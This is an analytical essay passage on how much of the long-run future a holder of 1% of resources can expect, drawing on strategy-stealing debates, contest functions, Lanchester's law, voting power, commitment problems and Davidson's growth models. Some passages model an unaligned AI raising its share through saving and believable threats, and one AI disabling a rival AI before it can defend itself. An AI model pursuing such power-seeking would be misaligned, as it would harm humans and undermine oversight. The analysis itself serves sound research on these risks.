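|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

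A moves first and has a button. If A presses it, the game ends, with a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. A can also surrender, which gives B the win, or pass the button to B. B then has the same three options, with a 60% chance of winning if B presses. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning, and they cannot both lose.

Solving such a game starts with the last decision. If A has passed, B can expect 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from pressing the button, 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 from passing and nothing from surrendering, so B will press. A can work this out in advance, and so expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from passing, 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from pressing first and a certain 2 from surrendering. A therefore surrenders, and B wins.

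Both players have the same button and the same odds, and A even has the first move. They differ in how they compare a shared loss with the other player's victory. For B the two are equally bad, so B risks nothing extra by gambling, and these values make B's threat to press the button believable. A would much prefer B's victory to a shared loss, so A can't make the same threat believable by copying B's plan.

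Changing the payoffs confirms this. If A were as indifferent to B's victory as B is to A's, surrendering and passing would both be worth nothing to A. A would press at once, with a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of catastrophe for both. If instead both players valued the other's victory at 2, both would pass, because passing gives each an even chance of 3 or 2, worth 2.5 on average, while pressing is worth only 1.8. Each would then win half the time, with no risk of catastrophe. Concern about catastrophe therefore puts a player at a disadvantage only when the other player doesn't share it, and in this game that disadvantage leaves A with no chance of winning.

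Wei Dai concluded that the assumption fails because the game isn't unit-sum. The two payoffs add up to 5 if B wins, 3 if A wins and 0 if both lose. He found it odd that so many people in AI safety rely on the assumption when technological races are plainly not zero-sum either, and he named the researcher Ryan Greenblatt as an example.

Greenblatt replied that the situation is mostly unit-sum once people have almost completely solved alignment, at least for those who care mainly about the long-run future. They want long-run resources, and he sees only a few ways to change the total, such as vacuum decay. He agreed that strategy-stealing doesn't work while alignment remains unsolved. He also accepted that strategy-stealing might require people to defend themselves in very unpleasant ways, like living in a sealed shelter and avoiding most outside ideas.

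Wei Dai answered that a war could destroy much of what the sides are competing for, and that the mere possibility of one is enough. He also mentioned a wasteful race for distant galaxies, on which he and Greenblatt disagreed. His game supports the point about possibility, because B's willingness to press the button decides who wins even though nobody presses it and nothing is lost. An observer who saw only that the total stayed intact could wrongly conclude that the players had been dividing a fixed prize. Greenblatt's reply does limit the example to cases where somebody can destroy a large part of the future.

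Another participant thought Wei Dai was attacking a position that few people hold, because people who bring up the assumption usually want to find specific reasons why it fails in a given situation and estimate how much those reasons matter. The same participant said that only two of Christiano's eleven failures come from breaking the unit-sum condition. A commenter who sided with Wei Dai complained that people often cite the assumption as if it were a theorem, although Christiano had presented it with some hesitation.

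### Values that cost something to keep

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took up the other failures in a talk in San Francisco in July 2025. He asked whether good values could survive competition even if people solved alignment completely and AI did all the work. He separated two problems that he thinks people often confuse. The first is wasteful competition, such as an arms race, where both sides would prefer smaller arsenals and so could gain by agreeing to stop. The second is that some values may put their holders at a disadvantage even without such waste, in which case the winning side has no reason to agree to a change.

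Carlsmith grants that the assumption looks convincing when someone who wants to maximise happiness competes with a paperclip maximiser, since only the final use of the resources differs. But many values limit what people do long before that final use. People who refuse to lie or steal give up some strategies. Others need to protect vulnerable humans, want time to reflect before they do anything irreversible, or would reject an efficient economy that ran on suffering. An actor without these concerns can put the resources it saves into growth.

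Carlsmith's extreme case is an actor with "locust-like" values, which wants to grow and consume resources as fast as possible as an end in itself. A paperclip maximiser would prefer to stop a wasteful race, because it needs the resources for paperclips. A locust-like actor has no other use for the resources, so it has no reason to agree to slow down. Carlsmith's main remedy is to prevent such actors from arising or to limit their growth, and he finds the amount of control this might require frightening.

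He conceded in the discussion that the example is "a little" unfair, since he could choose the competitor with the greatest advantage. An unwelcome set of values might also include scruples, or a need to protect fragile creatures. He also does not think values have a single ranking by competitiveness, because a shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land. The talk gives good reasons to doubt that all values compete equally well, but much weaker reasons to expect the worst values to win.

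A critique of an older argument by Christiano reaches a similar position from the opposite direction. In 2013 he had argued that people who care most about the future will have a disproportionate influence on it, because selection favours patience, and that their values are only modestly worse than his own by his own standards. The critique models groups of people whose values spread at different rates, using the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory:

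dx/dt = x(f − f̄)

Here x is a group's share of the population, f is the rate at which its values spread, and f̄ is the average rate across the population. A group's share grows as long as its values spread faster than average. If well-meaning people who care about the future start at 1% of the population and their values spread at a rate of 1.5, compared with 1 for everyone else's, they reach 60% after ten units of time.

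The critique then adds a group of fanatics who also care about the future. They start with only 0.2% of the population but spread at a rate of 1.8. The well-meaning group now peaks at just over 20%, when the fanatics already have about half of the population. After twenty units of time, the well-meaning group is back to roughly 1%, despite starting with five times as many people as the fanatics. The critique acknowledges that no group is likely to keep a constant lead in growth rate, and concludes that we should be deeply uncertain about the outcome. Patient people may also hesitate because they know how much they could get wrong, while someone who cares only about the next few years can make lasting changes to institutions.

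### Which way the errors run

For the AI in Christiano's scenario, most of these departures raise the expected share above 1%. It has a definite goal, saves everything, and doesn't need to keep any humans alive. Saving alone would raise its share to about 9%, and a believable threat could raise it to half. The main exceptions are its dependence on vulnerable machines and the chance that its goals repel the people it needs to persuade. For a human minority with 1% of the world and complicated values, most of the same effects would push the share below 1%.

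Small size gives an advantage of its own in only a few cases. A small holder has little to lose from a threat and can leave precautions that take a lot of resources to others. It also has more room to grow if it is unusually patient or its values are unusually persuasive. The other advantages come from what a holder wants, and for every holder that gains from them, another loses. Grace's figure is therefore still a fair estimate for a holder we know nothing else about. It is probably too low for an AI that cares only about the long run, as long as the holders of the other 99% don't combine to take its share.

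## Conflict, coalitions and the threshold at a majority

If the holders of the other 99% do combine against a small holder, its chances depend on how reliably the side with more resources wins. Economists model this with a *contest function*, a formula that calculates each side's chance of winning, or its share of the prize, from the resources each side commits. Gordon Tullock introduced the best-known contest function to study lobbying, in which rivals spend money to win a privilege. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that the same idea applies to wars, elections, lawsuits and rivalry between siblings.

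### How resources turn into victory

Suppose one side commits x units of resources and the other commits y. In Tullock's formula, the first side's chance of winning is

xᵐ / (xᵐ + yᵐ)

The exponent m measures how decisive an advantage in resources is. If m is 1, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total resources. A larger m favours the stronger side, and an m close to zero gives both sides nearly even chances. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, describe a way to derive the formula by multiplying each side's weapons by a random factor, with the larger result winning. In this derivation, a larger m means that luck matters less.

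The table shows what the formula implies when two sides own the whole world between them and commit everything they have.

| Share of all resources | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.1% | 1% | 0.01% | 0% |
| 10% | 25% | 10% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 40% | 44.9% | 40% | 30.8% | 1.7% |
| 49% | 49.5% | 49% | 48.0% | 40.1% |
| 51% | 50.5% | 51% | 52.0% | 59.9% |
| 60% | 55.1% | 60% | 69.2% | 98.3% |
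| 99% | 90.9% | 99% | 99.99% | 100% |

Grace's proportional figure holds only when m is 1. When m is above 1, the chance of winning rises fastest at a share of one half. There, each extra percentage point of the world adds about m percentage points to the chance of winning. A contest with an m of 10 has almost the same steep threshold as the invented rule in the first section.

Hirshleifer thinks military conflict is highly decisive, so a side gains enormously when its forces grow from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger. He compares this with T. N. Dupuy's study of battles between Allied and German forces in the Second World War, where the steepest part of the curve is generally close to equal strength. But as of 2007, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of contest functions, so any value of m for a struggle over the long-run future is a guess.

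Defenders often have an advantage, which the formula can include as an extra weight. Suppose a defender would win nine fights out of ten against an equal attacker. With 1% of the resources, its chance of beating the other 99% rises to about 8% if m is 1, but only to about 0.09% if m is 2. So even a large defensive advantage does little for a small holder when superior resources count heavily.

With more than two sides, the formula has a term for each side in the denominator. A holder of 1% who faces ninety-nine separate holders of 1% has a 1% chance whatever the value of m. If the ninety-nine unite and m is 2, their combined strength counts as 99², or 9,801, and the small holder's chance drops to 0.01%. If m is 0.5, uniting makes them weaker, because their combined strength counts as only about 10. The more decisive the conflict, the more its participants gain from forming a coalition.

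Hirshleifer preferred to make success depend on the difference between the two commitments, because Tullock's formula leaves a side that commits nothing with no chance at all. His version gives the first side a chance of

1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x)))

where k plays a similar role to m. With k at 0.04, a value he uses, a side with 1 unit against 99 has a 1.9% chance, and a side with nothing against 100 still has 1.8%. He expects this version to fit conflicts with places to hide, poor information and a victor who tires. It also allows for surrender. In one of his examples, a side that values the prize four times as much as its rival spends about 66 units, while the rival doesn't fight and still keeps about 7% of the prize. Even an unopposed conqueror has to find and collect the spoils.

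### The paradox of power

So far we have assumed that both sides commit all their resources to the conflict, but a rich side may have better uses for some of them. In *The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer 1991), poorer contenders often improve their position relative to richer ones because they have reason to put a larger fraction of their resources into fighting. The richer side improves its relative position only if conflict is decisive enough.

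Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain this with a model in which each side divides its resources between weapons and production, and the winner takes everything the two sides produce. Putting more into weapons improves a side's chance of winning but reduces the amount there is to win. If both sides are equally productive, they choose to put the same amount into weapons, however unequal their resources are, as long as the poorer side has that much. Each side then has an even chance of winning.

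When m is 1, the poorer side can match the richer side's weapons if it has more than a quarter of all the resources. A side with 30 units and a side with 70 would each put 25 into weapons, leaving 50 to fight over, of which each can expect 25. The poorer side has caught up with its rival, but both are worse off than if neither had armed and each had kept what it produced.

A side with 1 unit against 99 cannot match its rival, so it spends its only unit on weapons. The next table illustrates the model with this case.

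| Decisiveness (m) | Richer side's spending on weapons | Smaller side's chance of winning | Smaller side's expected holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 23.6% | 20.9 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 10.0% | 9.0 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 3.0% | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.2% | 0.2 |

When m is 1, the smaller side turns one unit into an expected nine, because it gives up almost no production by arming and nearly all of the prize comes from its rival. The richer side will probably win, so arming more heavily would mostly shrink its own prize. The smaller side's chance of winning stays above 1% until m reaches about 3.7.

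Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) give Vietnam as a real case of a small nation defeating a larger one. But the paradox of power depends on who is fighting and over what. *The paradox of power revisited* (Cruz and Torrens, 2019) models groups whose members also fight among themselves. In that model, the paradox holds within groups but not between them. Garfinkel and Skaperdas add that a richer side keeps some advantage if the two sides dislike risk or if their products are more useful together.

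For a struggle over the long-run future, the most doubtful assumption is that spending on weapons shrinks the prize. Suppose instead that the prize is the future itself, and that it stays the same size however much the two sides arm now. With an m of 1, the richer side will commit all 99 of its units if it values the future at least a hundred times as much as everything both sides own today. The smaller side's chance is then back to 1%. The paradox therefore helps a small holder mainly against rivals who care a great deal about present consumption, and much less against patient ones.

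### Lanchester's square law

Contest functions give the odds of winning but not the cost of victory, which also affects whether a strong side attacks. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of battle in 1916 that gives both. Suppose every unit on each side can fire at every enemy unit, and all units are equally effective. Each side then loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemies still fighting:

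dx/dt = −cy and dy/dt = −cx

Multiplying the first equation by x and the second by y makes their right-hand sides equal, so x² − y² stays constant during the battle. If x is larger at the start, the first side destroys the second and has √(x² − y²) units left, using the starting values of x and y. A side's strength therefore grows with the square of its numbers, because a larger force fires more shots and each of its members is less likely to be hit. To match 99 units, a single unit would have to be 9,801 times as effective as each of them.

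| Forces | Winner's losses | Losses per enemy unit destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 51 against 49 | 36.9 | 0.75 |
| 60 against 40 | 15.3 | 0.38 |
| 80 against 20 | 2.5 | 0.13 |
| 90 against 10 | 0.56 | 0.056 |
| 99 against 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

Defeating a small remnant takes far fewer resources than defeating a near-equal opponent. An actor with 99% can therefore take the last percentage point with fewer resources than any earlier one, whether or not it is worth taking. Hirshleifer treats Lanchester's model as the limit of Tullock's formula when the exponent m becomes infinite. In that limit, an actor's chance of winning jumps from zero to one as its forces overtake its opponent's.

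Under the square law, dividing a force also greatly weakens it. A force of 60 that meets two forces of 20 one after the other loses about 7 units, less than half of what it would lose against all 40 at once. If the side with 60 units splits into three groups of 20 that fight one at a time, a united force of 40 can destroy all three and have 20 units left. A minority can therefore win an open battle against a majority that does not fight together.

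Lanchester's model leaves out weapons that can destroy everything, and it assumes that both sides stay in the open until one of them is gone. Survivors who hide could take a lot of effort to remove, even if they would lose any battle within minutes.

### When one per cent holds the balance

Where people settle disputes by voting, or by counting who would join which side, a small holder's influence depends on how the others divide. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed an index of this influence in 1954. For every order in which the voters could join a coalition one at a time, there is one voter who turns it from losing to winning. The index defines a voter's power as the fraction of orders in which that voter is the decisive one.

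Suppose A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, and a decision needs 51.

| Order of joining | Decisive voter |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

If A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, A has four sixths of the power, while B and C have one sixth each. C is as powerful as B because A needs only one of them to form a majority, and they can't form one without A. If one vote moves from B to A, A can decide everything alone, and C's power falls from 17% to zero although C still has its vote. Acquiring the remaining 49 votes would give A no further power.

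A small holder can do even better when nobody has a majority. With weights of 49, 49 and 2, any two of the three can win, so each has a third of the power. Among a hundred voters of equal weight, each has 1%. The index treats all orders of joining as equally likely, so it overstates the power of an actor whose aims are so unpopular that the others would join each other first.

Winning coalitions may also fall apart. Rubinstein (1980), in *Stability of Decision Systems under Majority Rule*, starts from the problem that, for every alternative, some majority may prefer a different one. Suppose three equal holders divide a fixed prize by majority vote, and A and B agree to take half each. C can offer B 60% and keep 40%, which both prefer. A can then offer C half, and the bargaining can continue this way without end. A holder who gets nothing in one vote may therefore get half in a later one,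 as long as the losers keep their right to vote.

Forming a coalition can be difficult even when its members would benefit. Hughes, Anthony and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, generated 1,000 random games in which three players compete for a fixed prize. In 54% of them, a player who keeps to a fixed policy can leave the other two in a social dilemma, where each is tempted to abandon cooperation or afraid that the other will.

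In one game studied by Hughes and colleagues, a player wins everything by choosing differently from both of the others. Against an opponent who always makes the same choice, two allies can each get three eighths of the prize by copying that opponent three quarters of the time. But simple learning programs that each pursued their own reward tended never to copy the opponent, which gave it the whole prize. In their separate model of economic competition, programs did better when they could make contracts with each other. Two thirds of the players can thus lose everything to the remaining third because they lack binding agreements, and a majority able to make such agreements would not have this weakness.

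### What holds a majority back

A united 99% could take everything the other 1% owns in most of the cases above. But the rest of a country rarely seizes everything that one village or family owns, although it could easily overpower them. Part of the reason is the effort of organising the seizure. The organisers would have to agree on who does the work and how to divide the proceeds, and each participant would receive only a tiny part of the village's property.

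Law also deters a majority, but only while enough of its own members would act against those who break it. The conditions that keep people voting instead of fighting can change. *Vote or fight* treats voting and fighting as substitutes and tests this with data on civil conflict, voting and income since 1815. A country's income per person relative to the world's most productive economies matters for both, while its absolute income does not play the same role. If the same economic conditions influence both, a small holder can't assume that its legal protection would survive a large change in those conditions.

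Members of a majority may also fear being the next target. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008), in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*, emphasise that today's collective decisions determine who will have power over tomorrow's. Suppose three states hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the world's military strength, and the stronger side in any war takes everything. The first two could together conquer the third. But if they divided its strength in proportion to their own, they would hold about 53% and 47%, and the first could then conquer the second. The second state therefore has a selfish reason to defend the third, unless it can be sure of receiving at least 15 of the third's 25 percentage points.

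Such fears can sometimes protect everybody. Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, modelled states that all want more of a resource and have nobody to enforce agreements between them. They found at least one abstract case in which every state survives. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, describes a more fragile system, in which everyone can seize and defend resources. It lasts only if fighting is not very decisive and incomes stay above the minimum people need. Otherwise it may give way to a hierarchy, for example.

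These restraints mostly work on majorities made up of several independent actors. A single actor with 51% has no partners to negotiate with or fear, and it can ignore a law that only the other 49% would enforce. (A government in that position would still depend on soldiers and officials who might refuse to obey.) The important moment for a small holder is therefore when one actor no longer needs anyone else, which may come long before it owns everything.

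Even an actor in that position may prefer a settlement. Garfinkel and Skaperdas give three reasons: war destroys part of the prize, is risky, and can leave resources in less useful combinations, such as one country with too much land for its workers and another with too little. But what each side can demand in a settlement depends on how it would do in a war.

Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of the prize and the small holder has a 0.01% chance of winning the rest. Fighting is then worth only 0.008% of the prize to the small holder. If the two sides split equally what they save by avoiding war, the small holder gets about 10%. If the majority can make one final offer, it has to give up only slightly more than 0.008%. The 10% figure also depends on the small holder being able to cause a very destructive war, but a force of 1 in Lanchester's battle destroys almost nothing.

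### When the minority is growing

A settlement that both sides would accept can still fail if their relative power is about to change. The political scientist James Fearon made this argument in *Rationalist Explanations for War* in 1995. A rising power may sincerely promise to remain content with a small share, but once it is strong it can demand more, and nothing will force it to keep its promise. The declining power knows this and may attack while it can still win. Fearon called this a commitment problem, and it can cause a war even if both sides know each other's strength exactly.

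Suppose a majority has a 99% chance of winning a war now but expects its chance to fall to 60% in ten years, and a war at either time would destroy a tenth of the prize. If it attacks now, it can expect 99% of the remaining 90%, which is 89.1% of the original prize. If it waits, the minority will be able to get 36% by fighting and won't accept less, so the majority can keep at most 64%. It therefore attacks now, and the minority can expect only 0.9%. Both would have preferred a permanent division of 90% to 10%, but the minority has no way to commit to honoring it once it is stronger.

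More generally, let p be the majority's chance of winning now, q its chance later, and c the fraction of the prize that a war would destroy. Attacking now is better for the majority than even the best later settlement if

(p − q)(1 − c) > c

If war destroys a tenth of the prize, the majority attacks when it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than about 11 percentage points. If war destroys a hundredth, a fall of just over one point is enough, and if it destroys half, no fall is large enough to make the majority attack. Victories with small losses, like those in Lanchester's model, are therefore especially dangerous for a small holder that is expected to grow.

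How much growth the majority will tolerate also depends on how decisive fighting is. If war destroys a tenth of the prize and m is 1 in Tullock's formula, the majority has a reason to attack a minority that is set to grow from 1% of the world to more than about 12%. If m is 2, the limit rises to about 26%, because a small force stays harmless for longer. A majority that expects the minority to pass the limit has no reason to wait until it does.

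Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain that a side that gives the future enough weight may choose war despite its immediate costs, because winning can improve its position for a long time, while a series of short settlements leaves the contest open. Peace also has continuing costs. In the model in *Problems of Commitment in Arming and War* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2018), the two sides can't sign binding contracts about weapons, so they have to keep arming to protect their shares even when they settle.

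A patient small holder can raise its share by saving more than others, but its patience can also make a patient majority more likely to attack it. A growing minority therefore has a reason to hide its growth, or to accept limits it can't later undo. Two holders of 1% may have very different expected shares of the future if everybody knows that one of them will double every year, and the faster-growing one isn't necessarily better off.

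### Where future influence rises steeply

When conflict is decisive, almost all of the gain in the chance of winning comes before total control. When m is 2, moving from 49% to 51% of the world adds 4 percentage points to that chance, and when m is 10 it adds about 20. Moving from 99% to 100% adds 0.01 points when m is 2 and practically nothing when m is 10. The change is even more abrupt in the voting example, where A has complete power at 51 votes.

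When conflict is indecisive, however, the last percentage point is worth much more than one near the middle. With an m of 0.5, a rival with 1% of the world has a 9.1% chance of winning, so removing that rival raises the larger side's chance from 90.9% to 100%. But this happens only because small holders do far better than their size would suggest, and the gain is still much smaller than the half of the future that came with the last percentage point under the invented rule in the first section.

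Power also changes over time, which can create a threshold at a share other than one half. *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025) models successive generations that inherit power, invest in increasing it and compete for resources. Success depends on differences in power, as in Hirshleifer's second formula. If a player's chance of winning is p, the benefit of a little more power is proportional to p(1 − p). This benefit is largest when the chance is one half, and about twenty-five times smaller when it is 1% or 99%.

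Players who are far behind therefore stop investing and their power decays to zero, while closely matched players keep pace with each other. Depending on the starting point, the society settles into equality, rule by a few or dictatorship. Equality always becomes unstable once there are enough players, because each one's chance of winning becomes too small to justify the investment needed to stay level. In this model, a small holder's future depends on how close its power is to that of its strongest rivals, and it can be too far behind to catch up even if nobody has a majority.

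The dictator's incentive to gather more power fades as well. With the costs from Papazyan's three-player illustration, a dictator settles at about 41% of the greatest power the model allows. The dictator then wins about 83% of conflicts, and the two powerless rivals win about 9% each. This dominance is stable but well short of total control. It depends on players caring only about their own generation. Papazyan finds that if players are patient enough, the only stable outcome is for all of them to hold the maximum power.

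A head start can also bring dominance to an actor with much less than half of the world. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a first advanced AI system that wants to disable a second one before it can defend itself. The first succeeds if it can complete its attack before the second has arrived and prepared a defence. If the second arrives an average of 60 units of time after the first, and the attack takes an average of 6 and the defence 3, the first is almost certain to succeed. If the average delay is 15 and the attack takes an average of 30, with the same defence time, its chance is about 0.3%. The two systems' shares of the world's resources affect the result only by changing these times, so a small actor with a fast attack could become dominant even where a majority holder with a slow attack would fail.

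## Growth and unclaimed resources

A holder's share of the world can shrink without anyone attacking it, if everyone else grows faster. Shares stay the same while all economies grow at the same constant rate. If every economy doubles every thirty years, one that is eight times the size of another will still be eight times its size after a century, and a holder of 1% of the world will still have 1%. But if growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger, larger economies gain share at the expense of smaller ones.

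### Growth that accelerates with size

Tom Davidson explored this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for that research organisation which he calls speculative and tentative. He imagines the world after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI and robots that can do both the mental and the physical work of humans. A country today can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers. With AGI it could, because more output would pay for more AI systems and robots, which would then produce still more output. Davidson represents this with the equation

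Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k sets the overall pace. Under this equation a country's growth rate is always k times its current output, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. The table illustrates what happens to two countries that start with 60% and 40% of world output when k is 1.

| Time | Larger country's output | Smaller country's output | Larger country's share |
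|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.67 | 69% |
| 1.5 | 6.00 | 1.00 | 86% |
| 1.65 | 60.00 | 1.18 | 98% |

The smaller country nearly triples its output in this time. It follows the same path as the larger one, 0.83 units of time later, but this fixed delay leaves it further and further behind in output as growth accelerates. In Davidson's example, a country with 50% more output than its rival is 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of about 3%. If output later doubles every two years, that 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, and the leader produces 128 times as much as its rival.

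If the remaining 99% grows as one economy, the share of a holder of 1% falls to about 0.01% by time 1. If the 99% is instead divided into ninety-nine separate economies of equal size, all one hundred economies grow equally fast and the small holder keeps its 1%.

The equation would make the larger country's output infinite at about time 1.67, so the real acceleration has to stop earlier. Davidson thinks output would have to double every couple of years before one country could pull away from all the others, and that the limits of technology might allow doublings within weeks. He also notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much, and if they are right, the argument fails at its first step.

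### Trade and the return of the threshold

Countries that trade with each other grow together, so Davidson treats the trading bloc as the unit that matters. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If all other countries traded with each other and excluded it, its share would fall to 10% by time 1 under the equation. A country can therefore outgrow the world only if it starts with more than half of world output, since otherwise the others can form a larger bloc. This is the same one-half threshold that appeared in voting and in decisive wars.

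A small holder inside the largest bloc can keep its share. Davidson points out that leaving everyone's share of output unchanged is an obvious and seemingly fair way for trading partners to divide the gains from trade. But a holder whose share would shrink to nothing outside the bloc has little leverage to insist on that division.

Britain's history is weak evidence that one country could reach half of world output. Davidson notes that Britain's share rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. A similar eightfold rise relative to everyone else would take the United States to about 72% and China to about two thirds. But Britain's rise took four centuries and still left 92% of output elsewhere. A bloc is more likely to reach half. On Davidson's rough figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce 50.5% of world output, a majority so thin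 that Australia's departure alone would end it.

But no country makes everything it needs. Producing advanced computer chips takes many steps in many countries and requires machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Davidson grants that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third, but a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and at such growth rates it might make up its losses within weeks. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

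This reply assumes that both sides lose the same proportion of their output. Suppose the leader starts with 60 units of output and the rest of the world with 40. If the leader's output falls to a third and the rest of the world's falls only to a half, each side has 20 units and the leader has lost its advantage. A leader with a narrow majority therefore needs to know which side depends more on the other before it cuts the other side off.

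### Copying the leader

Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection to his argument. The leader has to discover new technologies, while others can copy them. This is why Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for parts of the last century. In AI, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 built on training techniques from American companies. OpenAI announced its model o1 with a graph relating performance to computing time, and the announcement made it much easier for others to build similar systems. Buyers can also take apart a chip or a robot, and can train their own AI on the output of someone else's.

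To stop this, a government would have to forbid its companies from making profitable sales. After AGI, those companies would have abundant mental labour to sell, while most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are abroad. In Davidson's example, German workers follow instructions from American AI systems to build advanced robots in German factories, and those robots then build the next generation there. Banning such deals would make the United States poorer in the short run but give it a larger share of a smaller world economy.

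He thinks a country would make this sacrifice only if it were unusually well coordinated and wanted to outgrow the others, for instance after a small group had seized power. A bloc of democracies might also do it to outgrow authoritarian states, and American export controls on AI chips are already a step toward this.

Readers of the essay disputed how much copying would help. One commenter argued that people learn from a rival's products at a human pace. If the leader's technology advanced a hundred times faster than normal, rivals would still need months to take a product apart and years to build factories, and by then the product would be obsolete. A six-month lead would equal about fifty years of ordinary progress. Leaks would also become rarer once AI systems did all the sensitive work, since no human employee would know the secrets. The commenter concluded that even a small country such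 as Israel might outgrow the rest of the world with a six-month lead, as long as nobody attacked or blockaded it.

Davidson replied that AI would speed up copying as much as invention, and that a copier starts with more clues than an inventor. The commenter was imagining humans trying to copy a superhuman AI, while Davidson assumed that both sides had capable AI, either their own or rented from the leader. Davidson accepted that reverse engineering might be too slow for a country using AI six months behind the frontier, but said the country could still catch up if AI progress then levelled off while industry kept growing for years.

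They also disagreed about bargaining. Davidson pointed out that a company like ASML could refuse to deal with the leader and wait six months for the runner-up, so it could demand a large part of the profits. The commenter expected the leader to buy the company, copy its machines or hire away its staff. Governments could also tax whatever the leader built on their territory, but the commenter doubted the money would help them much if the leader refused to sell them its best technology.

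This dispute affects small holders more than the rule about one half does. That rule compares actors with equal access to technology. If a six-month lead is worth decades, an actor's share of world output when the acceleration begins is a poor guide to its share at the end, which depends more on being early than on being large.

### Fifty-one, twenty-six, fourteen

A bloc that outgrows everyone else also sets a precedent for some of its members to outgrow the rest. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of output. Fifty-one of them trade only with each other and leave the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. Continuing the series gives groups of 14, 8, 5, 3 and finally 2. Members who foresee this might prefer that nobody forms the first bloc.

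He answers that people may take the risk anyway, as coup leaders do, or use AI to make binding promises not to split again. He finds two other answers more convincing: a shared ideology may hold the bloc together, and a government can stop part of its own country from breaking away.

The objection is also weaker for a risk-neutral member. If all 51 members are equally likely to survive every later split, each one's expected share remains 1/51, almost twice its original 1%. Only members who dislike risk, or who expect to be excluded early, have a reason to refuse.

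Davidson finds the argument from accelerating growth "pretty strong", especially for a bloc, but he doesn't know whether copying would prevent one country or bloc from passing 90% of world output. He leaves out military intervention, though a majority that sees itself being outgrown has the same reason to attack early as the declining state in Fearon's commitment problem.

Outgrowing the world doesn't by itself bring dominance either. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Davidson that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and about 1,000 times that of North Korea, yet nuclear weapons prevent the United States from imposing its will on either country. Davidson agreed that he should have discussed this, but replied that a country that outgrew the world would probably develop the technology to disable a rival's nuclear forces. Until then, a small nuclear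 power can protect what it has. It is less clear that it could use the threat of nuclear attack to claim a fair share of resources that nobody owns yet.

### Starting from a quarter of one per cent

In an appendix to his essay, Davidson considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company first gains a monopoly on the most advanced AI, and with it nearly all of the world's useful mental labour. It must then acquire more physical capital, such as machines and buildings, than everyone else combined before a competitor catches up. Davidson values the rest of the world's capital at about $400 trillion and generously assumes that the company starts with $1 trillion, or 0.25% of that amount, and has nine months to overtake it. The next table extends his calculation to slower growth, with the rest of the world's capital held constant.

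| The company's capital doubles every | Its capital after nine months | Its share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| month | $512 trillion | 56% |
| two months | $23 trillion | 5% |
| three months | $8 trillion | 2% |
| year | $1.7 trillion | 0.4% |

Davidson expects a doubling time of about a year just after AGI, which would leave the company far short. He later added that the relevant moment comes after AI has greatly improved its own software, when faster doubling is more plausible, but he still thought the company was unlikely to succeed. The result in the table is sensitive to the doubling time, since 0.25% of the world's capital brings a majority at one doubling time and 5% at another only twice as long.

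### Claims on the solar system

Even an extreme economic lead can be temporary. Once the leading country reaches the limits of technology, its economy stops growing, and the others can catch up. Davidson thinks the leader could make its position permanent by claiming resources that nobody owns yet, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. Capturing the rest could raise output about a billionfold, if raw materials allow it.

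He leaves open whether a modest lead would be enough to take most of this. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the solar system, especially if the others realised they would otherwise be at its mercy. It could get far more if early arrivals can keep others out, or if it dissuades other countries from resisting by convincing them that it will respect their sovereignty on Earth.

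Even if actors claim resources only in proportion to their economic output, their share of the future depends on their share of output when the claiming happens. If a country briefly produces 90% of world output and claims 90% of the solar system during that time, it keeps that 90% after its technological lead has gone. An actor with 1% of world output today might have only 0.01% by then, and would keep 0.01% of the solar system. *How to make the future better* likewise warns that a country or company could turn a temporary technological advantage into permanent material superiority in this way, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) includes races for resources beyond Earth among the "grand challenges" that rapid AI progress would bring.

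The first actors to expand into space need not be the largest ones on Earth. According to *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026), commercial companies such as SpaceX now lead this expansion, and the global space economy is just over $600 billion. That is about 0.6% of world output, so an actor with 1% of the world's economy could in principle outspend everyone now active in space.

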